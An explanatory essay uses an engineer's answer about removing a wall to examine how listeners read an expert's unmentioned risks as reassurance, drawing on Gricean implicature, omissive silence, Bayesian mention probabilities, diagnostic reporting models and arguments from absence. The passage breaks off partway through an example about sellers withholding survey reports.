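# Silence read as assurance when an expert answers without caveats

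## What does a listener hear when an expert gives an answer without caveats?

People who ask an expert a question usually take the answer to be complete. A caveat is a risk, exception, condition or limit that the expert states along with the answer, as in "yes, as long as the ground is dry". When an answer comes without one, listeners tend to conclude that there was nothing to warn about. Linguists and philosophers of language study how listeners infer things a speaker didn't say. Moral philosophers and judges have had to decide who is responsible for the harm when the inference is false.

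Suppose the owner of a flat wants a bigger kitchen and asks a structural engineer, "Can this wall come out?" The engineer looks it over and replies, "Yes, it carries no load." The answer is correct, but it doesn't mention three other problems. The plaster on the wall contains asbestos, which is dangerous to breathe once someone breaks the plaster. The owner's lease forbids removing any wall without the landlord's consent. And the engineer saw loose roof tiles on the way in that could fall on anyone using the front door.

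The asbestos makes the work the owner asked about hazardous. The lease prevents the owner from getting what they really want, a larger kitchen that no landlord can make them undo. The tiles are unrelated to the question, though they may well be the most urgent problem of the three.

The engineer's answer is true even if the landlord hasn't agreed to the work, because the meaning of "can" depends on who is answering. From the landlord's agent, "the wall can come out" would mean that removing it is permitted. From a structural engineer, it means that the ceiling will stay up, and the words "it carries no load" confirm that the engineer took the question that way. The engineer had good evidence for the answer, but the owner may still hire a sledgehammer in the belief that the job is safe.

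### How a true answer conveys something more

The standard account of how people understand more than a speaker says comes from the philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. He started from the idea that conversation is mostly a joint effort. The participants share a purpose, if only a loose one, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires, when it is needed. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims, which he compared to what people expect of each other when they do a job together.

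Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. Under Quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack evidence for, just as a cook who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt. Under Relation, they should be relevant. A cook mixing a cake has no use for a good book, and no use yet for an oven cloth. Under Manner, speakers should be clear, brief and orderly, just as a helper should make plain what he is doing and do it promptly.

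Grice wanted to know why it is reasonable for people to bring these expectations to talk. One of his suggestions fits the engineer's case well. A driver struggling with a stranded car has some hope that a passer-by will help. Once the passer-by joins in under the bonnet, the driver's expectations become stronger and more specific, unless the newcomer is plainly an incompetent meddler. Grice gave up this "quasi-contractual" picture as a general theory because quarrels and letters do not fit it, but a consultation does seem to. The owner had no claim on the engineer's thoughts about the wall until the engineer inspected it and gave an answer.

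For caveats, the maxims of Quantity and Relation matter most, and Grice was unsure about both. He wondered whether saying too much breaks any rule or merely wastes time, though he noted that surplus information can confuse people by raising side issues, and that hearers may look for some special point in it. An owner who asked about a wall and got a remark about roof tiles might wonder what the roof had to do with the wall. Grice also admitted that he found questions about relevance exceedingly difficult. In the engineer's case, the asbestos is relevant if the purpose of the conversation is to get the wall down, but not if it is to find out what holds the ceiling up. The engineer may not know which purpose it is because, as Grice remarked, people often give information, like money, without knowing how the recipient will use it.

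Grice coined the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without saying it. The hearer works it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In Grice's example, a driver standing beside a stationary car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but the driver infers that it is, or at least may be, because the reply would be useless if the passer-by believed it was shut.

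An implicature can be false even when the speaker's words are true. Someone can truthfully say there is a garage round the corner even if it closed years ago. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." He will gather that she isn't going. If Barb does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she may have misled Alan, but she hasn't lied. The owner of the flat is in much the same position as Alan, having drawn a false conclusion from a true answer.

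Speakers can also stop an implicature from arising, which Grice called cancellation. If Barb had added, "But I might be able to leave early," Alan would have drawn no conclusion about the party. The engineer could have said, "I checked only the load." Circumstances can also cancel an implicature. If an asbestos surveyor had been standing next to the engineer, waiting to speak, the owner probably would not have treated the engineer's answer as a complete assessment of the plaster.

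The engineer's "Yes, it carries no load" is narrower than a bare "yes". A careful listener could take the reason as a sign of what the engineer had and had not looked at, which would cancel the assurance about anything else. Another builder or engineer probably would take it that way. To a layperson, though, the reason may add to the assurance, because the owner hears that load was the thing to worry about with walls and that this wall has passed.

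### Silence and omission

*Silencing Conversational Silences* (Klieber, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of silence. In conversational silence, a person says nothing at all and means something by it. For example, a friend asks over lunch, "Are you still upset with me?", gets no reply, and correctly concludes that the answer is yes. In omissive silence, a person talks about one thing while staying silent about another. Klieber imagines a vice chancellor who gives a speech on a new diversity policy, with plenty of examples, and never mentions race.

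The engineer's silence about the asbestos is omissive, which makes it easy to miss. If the engineer had looked at the wall and said nothing, the owner would have noticed and asked again, but an answer that sounds complete gives them no reason to. The vice chancellor's listeners can notice that race is missing if they already know a diversity policy should cover it, but the owner of the flat came to the engineer because they don't know what the answer should cover.

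Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can carry an implicature. Grice defined implicature in terms of what people convey by saying something, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does not count cases of not saying something as implicatures, though it grants that they are similar in many important ways. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, sees no principled reason to exclude them. He argues that when people expect a speaker to say a certain thing and the speaker does not, the speaker conveys that they lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. He calls this an omissive implicature. The dispute matters little in the case of the wall, because the engineer did say something, and one can ask either what "Yes, it carries no load" conveyed or what the missing sentence about asbestos conveyed.

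Swanson's definition is useful mainly because it is weak. A person can lack sufficient reason to mention something without believing that it is absent. Swanson borrows a case from the philosopher Ishani Maitra in which a man on a subway car shouts racist abuse at a woman and no other passenger objects. The others may agree with him, think he should be free to say what he likes, or be afraid of him. Each of these would explain why a passenger had insufficient reason to speak, and we can't tell from the silence which one applies.

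### What the omission could mean

The owner of the flat faces the same problem, usually without noticing it. Take the asbestos and the lease together. The engineer's failure to mention a risk is open to at least these readings:

- There is no risk. The engineer thought about what could go wrong and found nothing. This is the reading that the owner is inclined to adopt.
- The engineer does not know. Grice has two people planning a holiday in France, one of whom asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France," and the first concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. An engineer who looked only at how the wall bears weight may have no idea what is in the plaster.
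- The engineer thinks the risk is minor. It crossed the engineer's mind, but old buildings are full of such things and it did not seem worth a sentence.
- The engineer thinks it is obvious. Surely anyone with a lease knows that the landlord has to agree.
- The engineer is hiding it. Perhaps a relative of the engineer's has been hoping for the demolition work.

The owner hears the same five words whatever the engineer's reason for leaving out a caveat, but is as safe as they feel only if the reason is that there is no risk. If the engineer does not know whether there is a risk, there may be one. If the engineer thinks the risk is minor or obvious, or is hiding it, then the engineer believes it exists.

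Linguists have found a similar variety of silences in written texts. *Textual silence and the discourse of homelessness* (Huckin, 2002) distinguished five types of omission and applied the scheme to American newspapers. *Identifying textual silence in scientific research articles* (Dressen, 2002) reports that Huckin counted any omission of information pertinent to the topic as a textual silence. Two of his types match readings on the list above. In presuppositional silence the writer leaves out what readers can be assumed to know, and in manipulative silence the writer deliberately conceals something from them. Huckin's example of manipulative silence is that newspaper reporters routinely attributed homelessness to drugs, insanity or laziness and seldom mentioned other causes.

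His other types suggest that the list of readings should stay open. Some writers keep quiet out of tact or confidentiality. Dressen's account of the scheme also allows for accidental omissions, and the engineer may have forgotten to mention the plaster. The conventions of a trade can also require omissions. In geology, Dressen's own subject, field researchers never report in their articles that they slept badly because of fleas, or that they collected a rock with an automatic rifle pointed at their back. Geologists who read these articles know that the genre leaves such things out, so they don't infer from the omission that the expedition was comfortable.

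This seems to me<br>

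## By what steps does "not mentioned" become "not there"?

The owner of the flat takes two steps to get from "the engineer didn't mention asbestos" to "there is no asbestos", but so quickly that they feel like a single thought. The reassurance comes from the second step, which depends on an assumption about what the engineer knows.

Linguists worked out the steps using simpler examples. When someone says that Kai had some of the peas last night, listeners infer that Kai didn't have all of them. Gerald Gazdar held that such a sentence conveys the speaker's certainty that Kai left some. Scott Soames and Laurence Horn objected that Grice's maxims support only the weaker conclusion that the speaker isn't certain Kai finished them, since the speaker may have left the table early. In *Scalar Implicatures in Complex Sentences*, Sauerland (2004) keeps both conclusions and uses the letter K, for certainty,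 to tell them apart.

Let p stand for "the plaster contains asbestos" and K p for "the engineer is certain that p". The owner's reasoning then runs like this:

1. Under the maxim of Quantity, an engineer who was certain of the asbestos would have mentioned it, because anyone about to break the plaster needs to know. The engineer didn't mention it. So the engineer is not certain that there is asbestos: not K p.
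2. The owner assumes that the engineer knows about the plaster one way or the other: K p or K not-p. This is the competence assumption. Since the silence has ruled out K p, the engineer must be certain that there is no asbestos: K not-p.

"Not K p" is a very weak conclusion. It is true of an engineer who never thought about the plaster, and of anyone who knows nothing about the building. Sauerland calls it a primary implicature and calls "K not-p" a secondary one, because a hearer has to assume more to reach it. The owner can accept the engineer's words by trusting only that the engineer is truthful. To reach "not K p", the owner must trust the engineer to follow all of Grice's maxims, and to reach "K not-p", the owner must also assume that the engineer is competent.

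*Exhaustive interpretation of complex sentences* (van Rooij and Schulz, 2004) has a similar pair, a weak and a strong reading of the same answer. In the paper, the operator stands for knowledge rather than certainty, which makes the last step easy. Nobody can know something false, so if the engineer knows there is no asbestos, there is none. If the engineer is only certain, the owner also has to trust that the engineer is right.

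This reasoning fails at different steps for the three problems in the flat. With the asbestos, "not K p" is true if the engineer never examined the plaster, but the competence assumption is false. The same is true of the lease, though the owner has less excuse for assuming competence there, since a structural engineer has no obvious way of knowing what a tenant signed. With the roof tiles, the reasoning fails at the start, because the engineer saw that they were loose but didn't think the question was about the roof.

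### How much knowledge hearers assume

Hearers can treat a speaker as partly informed. Suppose someone asks, "Who knows the answer?" and hears, "Peter, Mary, or Sue." A speaker who knew exactly who had the answer would have named the right person, so this speaker isn't fully informed. Yet hearers still tend to conclude that only one of the three knows. Van Rooij and Schulz explain this by supposing that hearers credit the speaker with as much knowledge as the answer allows.

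On that account, admitting one gap does little to reveal the others. If the engineer had added, "There may be a pipe in there, I can't tell," the owner would have learned that the engineer was unsure about pipes, but could still have assumed the engineer knew about the plaster. The remark might even have made the engineer sound more thorough.

Another of the owner's arguments for competence is that an expert who didn't know would have said so. In *Whereof One Cannot Speak*, Anvari builds on work by the linguist Danny Fox to defend a demanding version of this idea. If a question makes some matter relevant, the reply should reveal whether the speaker believes it, disbelieves it or doesn't know. In Fox's example, a lawyer asks a witness where John was at the time of the murder. A witness who has no idea must say so rather than stay silent.

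Anvari concedes that silence may be a poor test case, because people dislike it whenever it is someone's turn to act, whatever the purpose of the exchange. He instead draws his evidence from answers that add no information. When everyone already knows that John has a wife, "John is married" is a bad reply to "Who is John's wife?", even from someone who doesn't know who she is. It sounds evasive, and the honest reply is "I don't know."

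If engineers follow this rule, the owner has some reason to take an engineer's silence about the plaster as a sign that the engineer knows about it. But the rule covers only matters that the question made relevant. An engineer who thought the question was about load could follow the rule without ever admitting that they know nothing about asbestos.

### What makes an answer complete

Which omissions count depends on the question the speaker was expected to answer. "It's raining" doesn't normally suggest that John didn't sneeze, but Sauerland points out that it does if the question was whether it is raining and whether John sneezed. A shared purpose can have the same effect. In another of his examples, Kai's parents have promised him a small reward for washing his hair, a medium one for eating his peas or broccoli, and a big one for tidying his room. If one parent reports at bedtime that Kai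 had peas or broccoli, the other can infer that he hasn't tidied his room.

Some questions call for every item. If the answer to "Who called yesterday?" is "Peter", people normally understand that nobody else did. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, whose work van Rooij and Schulz extend, captured this in a formula:

exh(F, B) = F(B) ∧ ¬∃B′ (F(B′) ∧ B′ ⊂ B)

Here B is the set of things that have the property the question asks about, and F is what the answer requires of that set. B must satisfy F, and no smaller set B′ contained in B may satisfy it, so the hearer takes the set to be as small as the answer permits. The answer "Peter" requires only that Peter be among the callers, so the smallest set contains Peter alone. If the owner had asked, "What are the risks?" and the engineer had said, "Dust and noise," the smallest set would have contained dust and noise but not asbestos.

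Other questions need only one item. If a visitor asks, "Where can I buy a paper?" and hears, "At the station," they don't conclude that nowhere else sells papers. Linguists call this a mention-some reading, as opposed to a mention-all reading. Van Rooij and Schulz propose that the asker's needs help determine which reading applies. Someone who wants to stay safe, unlike the visitor, needs to hear about every risk, because any one left out could still hurt them.

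"Can this wall come out?" can mean two things. It might mean "Is there a way to take this wall out?", and then one way is enough for a yes, even if it involves asbestos removers and a letter from the landlord. It might also mean "Is there anything against taking this wall out?", and then the engineer would have to consider every obstacle before saying there was none. The engineer can truthfully say yes to the first question while the owner thinks they have heard that there are no obstacles.

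A yes-or-no question also makes it harder to notice how little the engineer has covered. When the question was "Who called yesterday?" and the answer was "Not Peter," many of the people van Rooij and Schulz consulted thought the answer left open whether anyone else had called. If the owner had asked, "What are the risks?" and the engineer had replied, "Not collapse," the owner would presumably have asked about the other risks. "It carries no load" gives the owner much the same information, but after a "yes" it sounds like a complete answer.

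Strictly, a "yes" to the owner's question confirms only what the owner asked. In another example from the same paper, someone asks, "Do you have some apples?" and gets the reply, "Yes, I have some apples." The reply doesn't imply that the speaker lacks the rest of the apples, because "some" came from the question. By the same reasoning, the "yes" shouldn't reassure the owner about asbestos. If it does, the owner must be treating it as the answer to a larger, unspoken question, such as "Is there anything I should know before I start?"

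### Why silence can also mean "yes"

The two-step derivation is flawed because it can support opposite conclusions from the same silence. The engineer said neither that there was asbestos nor that there was none, and either remark would have made the answer more informative. If the owner applies the Quantity step to the missing "there is no asbestos", it follows that the engineer isn't certain there is none. With the competence assumption added, the engineer must be certain that there *is* asbestos.

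Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Swanson illustrates it with the sentence "Prayer is permitted here." People take this to convey that prayer is not required, since a speaker who thought it was would have said "required". But a speaker who thought prayer was optional could have said "optional", and nobody concludes from the absence of that word that prayer is required. Brevity can't explain the difference, because the sentences with "permitted", "required" and "optional" are about equally long and simple.

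He explains this by how useful and how surprising the two possible messages are. Someone who learns that prayer is not required knows what they may do, but someone who learns only that it is not optional still has to find out whether it is compulsory or forbidden. Compulsory prayer would also be surprising, and speakers can't rely on hearers to pick up something surprising from a hint, so if prayer is compulsory, it is best to say so.

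Similarly, the owner expects an engineer who knew of asbestos in the wall to mention it, because it would be new information and would change what the owner did next. The owner doesn't expect a list of the dangerous substances that the wall doesn't contain.

Whether a hearer takes "not mentioned" to mean "not there" depends on what they already expected. Suppose that nearly every wall in the building contains asbestos and every builder in the area knows it. Those builders would expect the engineer to mention the plaster only if it were clean. If the engineer told one of them that the wall carried no load and said nothing about the plaster, the builder would assume it contained asbestos and bring a mask. The same words could leave the owner, who doesn't expect asbestos, believing that there was none.

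People routinely assume things are normal unless told otherwise, because only an exception would be worth mentioning. A cook shells the eggs even if the recipe leaves out that step, and a driver whose mechanic returns the car without mentioning the brakes assumes they work.

The wording of the question can also reverse the inference. Suppose a walker shows a guide a basket of mushrooms and asks, "Which of these are poisonous?" If the guide points to two, the walker assumes the rest are safe. If the walker had asked, "Which of these can I eat?", the same answer would have led the walker to throw the rest away. Under the formula above, the hearer keeps the set named in the question as small as possible in both cases. "Can this wall come out?" doesn't name a set, so the owner has to supply one.

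### Reasons for saying nothing

Most accounts of implicature try to explain why a speaker said one thing rather than another, while Swanson asks why the speaker didn't say the other thing. An omissive implicature doesn't settle the reason for the omission, so the hearer has to look for one. Manners or an employer's instructions may explain it as easily as what the speaker believes.

In one of his cases, a nurse tells a patient in a waiting room, "You can come in now." No patient would conclude that going in is optional, although the reasoning that worked for prayer leads to that conclusion, since the nurse didn't say "You have to." Both of them know that "You have to come in now" would sound pushy, so politeness explains why the nurse didn't say it. The obvious explanation for why the nurse didn't add "but you don't have to" is that it would have been false.

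The U.S. Steel Corporation made brutal use of convict labour in Alabama in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. An interviewer asked a company spokesman whether there were convicts in a certain burial ground. The circumstantial evidence was overwhelming, but the spokesman answered, "Possibly, quite possibly", and added that he was unable to say that there were. Saying so would have exposed the company to liability whatever he believed, so his failure to say it doesn't show that he doubted it. Swanson thinks it is more revealing that he never said there might *not* be convicts there. On this reading, the spokesman conceded that there were, but in a way he could later deny.

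Listeners could understand the nurse and the spokesman because they could see why each had held back. The owner of the flat can't see what might be holding the engineer back. If the engineer's insurer has forbidden any comment on materials, the owner can learn almost nothing about the plaster from the engineer's silence, but won't know to disregard it.

Asking several experts may not help much. Swanson describes a table of diners who would all like hot sauce, but none wants to send the waiter on a special trip. When the waiter asks if they need anything else, nobody speaks, and soon everyone accepts that nobody wants anything. If an electrician and a kitchen fitter have also looked at the wall, each of the three experts may have left the plaster for another to mention, while the owner assumes that none of them had anything to report.

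He doubts that any general rule settles how to read an omission. Usefulness, surprise, politeness and professional duty help explain particular cases, but he treats them as rules of thumb with exceptions. That seems right for the owner's case too, and it means the derivation with K works only if the hearer has already judged what this speaker, in this job, would have bothered to say.

### Did the engineer mean it?

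The owner would conclude that there was no asbestos even if the engineer had never thought about it. In that case, the engineer can't have meant that there was none. On Grice's definition, a speaker who implicates something expects the hearer to be able to work it out, and this engineer had no such expectation.

Philosophers have argued about a related case, in which a person hears a claim and says nothing at all. Klieber's *Conversational silence, reconsidered* criticises Sanford Goldberg's view that such silence falls short of meaning in Grice's sense. To mean something in this sense, a person must intend the audience to recognise what they are trying to communicate, partly by recognising that intention. Grice contrasted this with a parent who leaves out a vase that the child has broken, so that the other parent will see it, and with someone who plants another person's handkerchief at a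 crime scene. Both get someone to believe something without telling them anything. Goldberg thinks that silence in response to a claim is usually like this.

Goldberg also thinks that a speaker can be justified in drawing a conclusion from a listener's silence, even if the silence is not a message. In a cooperative conversation, people are entitled to expect that someone who stays silent has not rejected what they just heard, because agreement is the default and only disagreement calls for a remark. The entitlement lapses if objecting would be difficult, improper, harmful to the objector or not worth the trouble.

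Klieber replies that people do communicate by silence, and often what they communicate is not assent. In a scene from the television series *Dear White People*, a student tells his strict father about a planned trip to Toronto. The father says nothing, and the son mumbles to his girlfriend that they aren't going. The father wanted his son to understand that he disapproved, and to understand it by recognizing that the silence was meant to convey this. Goldberg thought this kind of intention was missing. Klieber therefore proposes extending Grice's definition so that a person can implicate something by remaining silent as well as by speaking.

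The father's silence seems to show that people can mean things by saying nothing, but not that the engineer did. The engineer's silence was omissive rather than conversational, and Klieber says the two need different treatment. An engineer who never thought of asbestos wasn't trying to tell the owner anything about it, so Klieber and Goldberg could agree about this case.

Swanson might not, because he holds that people can implicate things by accident. His example is the philosophical canon. The philosopher Charles Mills asked where one could find Locke's letter on the treatment of the Indians, or Kant's work on the personhood of black people, and took these gaps as good evidence that the subjects didn't much interest these philosophers. Swanson goes further and says that they implicated that the subjects were less important, whether or not they meant to. But he says the mathematician Georg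 Cantor implicated nothing about the Reconstruction era by never writing about it, since nobody could reasonably expect him to.

Even if people can implicate things by accident, the engineer doesn't give the owner an assurance this way. An omissive implicature conveys only that the speaker lacked sufficient reason to speak. Even that is doubtful in the forgetful engineer's case, because the asbestos was an excellent reason to speak and the engineer wasn't aware of it. The owner alone makes the further inference that the plaster is clean.

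A simpler explanation is that the engineer meant nothing about the plaster and the owner treated the silence as evidence. A smoke alarm means nothing by staying quiet, but if it would have gone off in a fire, its silence is a good reason to think there isn't one. An engineer who checked the plaster, found no asbestos and expected the owner to infer this from the answer could be said to have meant that there was none. The owner can't tell from the answer which kind of engineer gave it, but doesn't need to in order to have evidence. They need to know how likely this engineer would have been to mention asbestos if it had been there.

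## How strong is an expert's silence as evidence that there is no risk?

The chance that the engineer would have mentioned asbestos if the plaster contained it is the mention probability, written m. The owner also needs a starting figure, r, for how likely asbestos was before the engineer answered. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. After an answer that leaves asbestos out, the chance that it is there is:

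r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)]

The part before the slash covers the cases where asbestos is present and the engineer doesn't mention it. The part in square brackets covers all the cases where the engineer doesn't mention asbestos, including every case where the plaster is clean. This version of the rule assumes that engineers never mention asbestos when there is none, either to raise a false alarm or to give the all-clear.

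Estimating m is easier in parts. To mention the asbestos, the engineer has to know about it, think it relevant to this question, and be willing to say so. So m is the chance that the engineer knows, times the chance that an engineer who knows thinks it relevant, times the chance that one who knows and thinks it relevant is willing to say so.

Suppose that 1,000 owners consult engineers about 1,000 walls and that one wall in ten contains asbestos, so r is 10%. If each of the three factors is 0.9, m is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. Of the 100 owners whose walls contain asbestos, about 73 get a warning and 27 don't. The other 900 have no asbestos and hear nothing about it. So 927 owners hear nothing, and 27 of them, or about 2.9%, have asbestos.

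Suppose the engineers know just as much and are just as willing to talk, but the owners ask, "Can this wall come out?" and most engineers take the question to be about load. Only one in five of those who know about the asbestos thinks it belongs in the answer. With relevance at 0.2, m falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.162. About 16 owners get a warning and 84 don't, so the chance of asbestos after silence is 84 in 984, or about 8.5%, barely below the original 10%.

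An owner who reads that silence as if the engineer had been looking for hazards will think the risk is about a third of what it is. The mistake is easy to make because the engineer's qualifications and reputation for honesty don't reveal it. They help the owner judge whether the engineer would know about a hazard and be willing to mention it, but not whether the engineer would consider it relevant. Relevance depends on how the engineer understood the question, and owners usually assume the engineer understood it as they did.

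High values for two of the factors can't make up for a low third, because m is never higher than the lowest of the three. If the engineers knew about every case of asbestos and were always willing to say so, but relevance stayed at 0.2, the chance of asbestos after silence would still be about 8.2%. The competence assumption amounts to setting knowledge at 1, which doesn't raise a low value for either of the other factors.

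For the lease, the weak factor is the engineer's knowledge. Suppose that 70% of leases in the area forbid removing walls and that a structural engineer has a 5% chance of knowing what a given lease says. Even with relevance and willingness at 0.9 each, m is only about 0.04. The engineer's silence then lowers the chance that the lease forbids the work from 70% to 69%, which gives the owner almost no reason to feel reassured.

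### When a small chance is worth a question

Even a 2.9% risk may be too high for the owner to pick up the sledgehammer. Asbestos can kill people decades after they breathe it. If a reliable laboratory test of the plaster costs £50, it is worth buying at a 2.9% risk as long as the owner would pay more than about £1,700 (£50 divided by 0.029) to avoid the exposure. At 8.5%, the threshold drops to about £590. Most people would probably pay much more than either amount to avoid filling their home with asbestos dust.

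Asking the engineer is even cheaper. "Is there anything in the plaster I should worry about?" brings relevance close to 1, and an engineer who doesn't know can say so. The owner therefore has reason to ask even if the engineer's silence was good evidence. If the unmentioned risk were only scuffed paint in the next room, the owner could sensibly accept the 8.5% chance and go ahead with the work.

### What patients leave out

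Doctors also have to interpret omissions, because patients choose which symptoms to mention. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot and Shachter, 2013) tried to make diagnostic software do the same. Such programs usually treated a symptom that nobody had entered as unknown, so it had no effect on the diagnosis. Peot and Shachter thought this was wrong, because people are more likely to report that they have a symptom than that they don't, and they tend to report severe symptoms before mild ones.

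How much a doctor can learn from what a patient doesn't mention depends on the question. If the doctor asks, "Do you have a rash?" and the patient says yes, the doctor learns nothing about headaches. If the doctor asks, "What is bothering you today?" and the patient answers, "I have a rash," the doctor can also infer that the patient probably doesn't have a severe headache or clenching chest pain. Peot and Shachter call the first question a closed probe and the second an open probe. "Can this wall come out?" is a closed probe, even if the owner treats the reply as the answer to an open one.

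Their model uses two numbers for each symptom. Reportability, P, is the chance that a patient who has the symptom will report it, so it corresponds to m. Reporting bias, B, is how many times as likely patients are to mention the symptom when they have it as when they don't. In one example, a rash has a reportability of 0.95 and a bias of 5. A patient with a rash then has a 5% chance of not mentioning it. A patient without one has a 19% chance of saying so and an 81% chance of not mentioning rashes at all.

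An unreported symptom multiplies the odds that the patient has it by:

B(1 − P) / (B − P)

For the rash, this is 0.05 divided by 0.81, or about one sixteenth. If patients hardly ever volunteer that a symptom is absent, B is very large and the expression is close to 1 − P, which is the asbestos calculation in another form. If B is 1, the expression equals 1 and the omission is worthless as evidence, no matter how high the reportability is. An engineer's silence about asbestos would likewise be worthless as evidence if the engineer mentioned clean plaster as often as asbestos.

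Peot and Shachter tested the idea on a program that a hand surgeon had designed for a clinic where more than three-quarters of the patients had carpal tunnel syndrome. They entered three symptoms of a different disorder, cubital tunnel syndrome. Without the new model, the program rated carpal tunnel syndrome almost as likely as the right diagnosis because it was so common at the clinic. With reportability at 0.9, raising the reporting bias cut the probabilities of the competing disorders by more than a factor of ten. This demonstration used a single case, and Peot and Shachter chose the reporting figures rather than measuring them. They also conceded that the final diagnosis may not change much, since an omission stops having an effect once the doctor asks about the symptom directly.

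In another calculation, they assigned a rash and a heart attack a prior probability of 1% each. If a patient reports a rash and doesn't mention chest pain, the chance of a heart attack falls to 0.18%. If a patient reports chest pain and doesn't mention a rash, the chance of a rash falls only to 0.4%. The first drop is larger because someone who bothers to report a rash is evidently forthcoming and would surely have mentioned chest pain, whereas someone with chest pain may have forgotten about the rash.

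The same reasoning is less reliable for the engineer than for patients, who generally know whether their chest hurts. It implies that a warning about dust would have given the owner more reason to think there was no asbestos, but an engineer can warn about dust without knowing what is in it.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People also learn from silence when they haven't asked anyone anything. Someone who follows the news can be confident that none of London's bridges collapsed last week, because a collapse would have been widely reported. Sanford Goldberg has studied this reasoning too, in a chapter named after its usual form, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

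Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list five conditions from Goldberg's earlier book *Relying on Others*. Goldberg holds that if they are all met, the resulting belief is reliable enough to be knowledge, provided it is true:

- Source existence: there is a source on which the person relies for news of this kind.
- Reliable coverage: the source would find out about such a thing and report it.
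- Sufficient interval: enough time has passed for the source to do so.
- Silence: the person has not in fact received such a report.
- Receptivity: the person would have picked up the report if there had been one.

The owner of the flat has a source, the engineer, and has heard no warning. The engineer's coverage may be reliable for cracks and loads but not for plaster. The interval was also too short, because nobody can reliably identify asbestos by looking at a wall, and the engineer answered before a laboratory could have tested a sample. Receptivity, or whether the owner would notice a warning, would matter more if the engineer had sent a written report, since the warning might be in an appendix the owner never opened.

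Pedersen and Kallestrup's principle of good coverage says that, for a high proportion of claims in some area, a person has evidence for a claim from the source if and only if the claim is true. Because the principle requires only a high proportion, it allows for errors such as the obituary of the elder George Bush that *Der Spiegel* published online in December 2012, while he was still alive. They argue that where the principle holds, lacking good enough evidence to believe a claim is itself good enough evidence to believe it is false.

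This contradicts the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it against critics of the Iraq war who pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction. Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he wasn't entitled to use it. Whether he was entitled to depends on how likely searchers would have been to find the weapons if Iraq had possessed them.

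Bayes' rule allows for weaker conclusions than Goldberg's conditions do. The owner can't know the plaster is clean from the silence of a source with patchy coverage. That silence may still be a reason to think asbestos is a little less likely, though at m = 0.162 the reason is very weak.

### When arguments from absence are sound

Logic textbooks have traditionally treated reasoning from a lack of evidence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A stock example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But it can be reasonable to argue, after a large trial, that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. The drug argument gets stronger as the tests become more likely to reveal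 side effects if there are any.

*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) added the idea of epistemic closure. A source is closed if it contains everything there is to know on some matter. A railway timetable is closed, so if it doesn't list a station, the train doesn't stop there. Other sources are closed only to a degree. Suppose someone asks whether Smith is coming to the office picnic, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everyone has answered, he is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

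In one study, 72 undergraduates judged arguments about trains, library books, medical notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. The students always found an argument from what a source left out less convincing than one from a positive statement, but the size of the difference depended on the source. In the library case, they were more willing to conclude that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as missing (6.2 on average) than to conclude that it was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as on the shelf (4.0). Presumably they expected a catalogue to show which books were missing.

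An engineer's answer may be complete enough about load that the absence of a warning is good evidence that there is no load risk, but that doesn't mean the answer also covers every risk to the plaster.

An absence is also more informative if it was unlikely to happen by chance. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, point out that something that hasn't happened may be impossible or may just not have happened yet. In two experiments, they varied how strongly people should have expected an absence, and found that people's judgments about whether it was a coincidence or part of a pattern fitted a simple Bayesian model.

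Repeated silence can therefore reveal that a source doesn't cover a subject. Suppose a property manager sends one engineer to 50 old flats, each with a 10% chance of asbestos, and the engineer never mentions it. If the engineer had a 0.729 probability of mentioning asbestos when it was present, the chance of getting no warnings in 50 answers would be only about 2%. If the probability were 0.162, the chance would be about 44%. The manager should begin to suspect that this engineer doesn't report asbestos. The owner of a single flat has only one answer, which is too few to show such a pattern.

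### When silence is bad news

In the cases so far, the expert left out a warning, and the silence was more or less reassuring. An expert can also leave out something good. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) described a fictional applicant for a mathematics degree, James, to 95 undergraduates. His reference said only that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. It lowered the students' opinion of his application when it came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his A-levels, but made no reliable difference when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. If the teacher praised James's mathematics first, the remark about punctuality improved his chances.

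This is because a teacher who thought James was good at mathematics would almost certainly have said so. Harris and colleagues compare the probability that a source says nothing if the claim is true with the probability that it says nothing if the claim is false. Silence is evidence against the claim if the first probability is lower, evidence for it if the first is higher, and not evidence either way if the two are equal. The students' estimates of these probabilities predicted their ratings only roughly, with a correlation of 0.43. Nearly all the students gave estimates that implied at least some loss of confidence in James. They included most of those who read the tutor's letter, even though that letter had no reliable effect.

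The teacher was honest and wanted to help James. A seller's silence about defects is even more suspicious, because the seller gains if the buyer doesn't find out about them. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers who reason carefully should take such silence as very bad news.

Suppose flats for sale are identical except for hidden repairs, which will cost £0, £10,000, £20,000 or £30,000, each equally common. Every seller has a surveyor's report giving the true figure. Sellers can show the report or withhold it, but can't forge it. Buyers know all this, and reduce their offers by the repair bill they expect.

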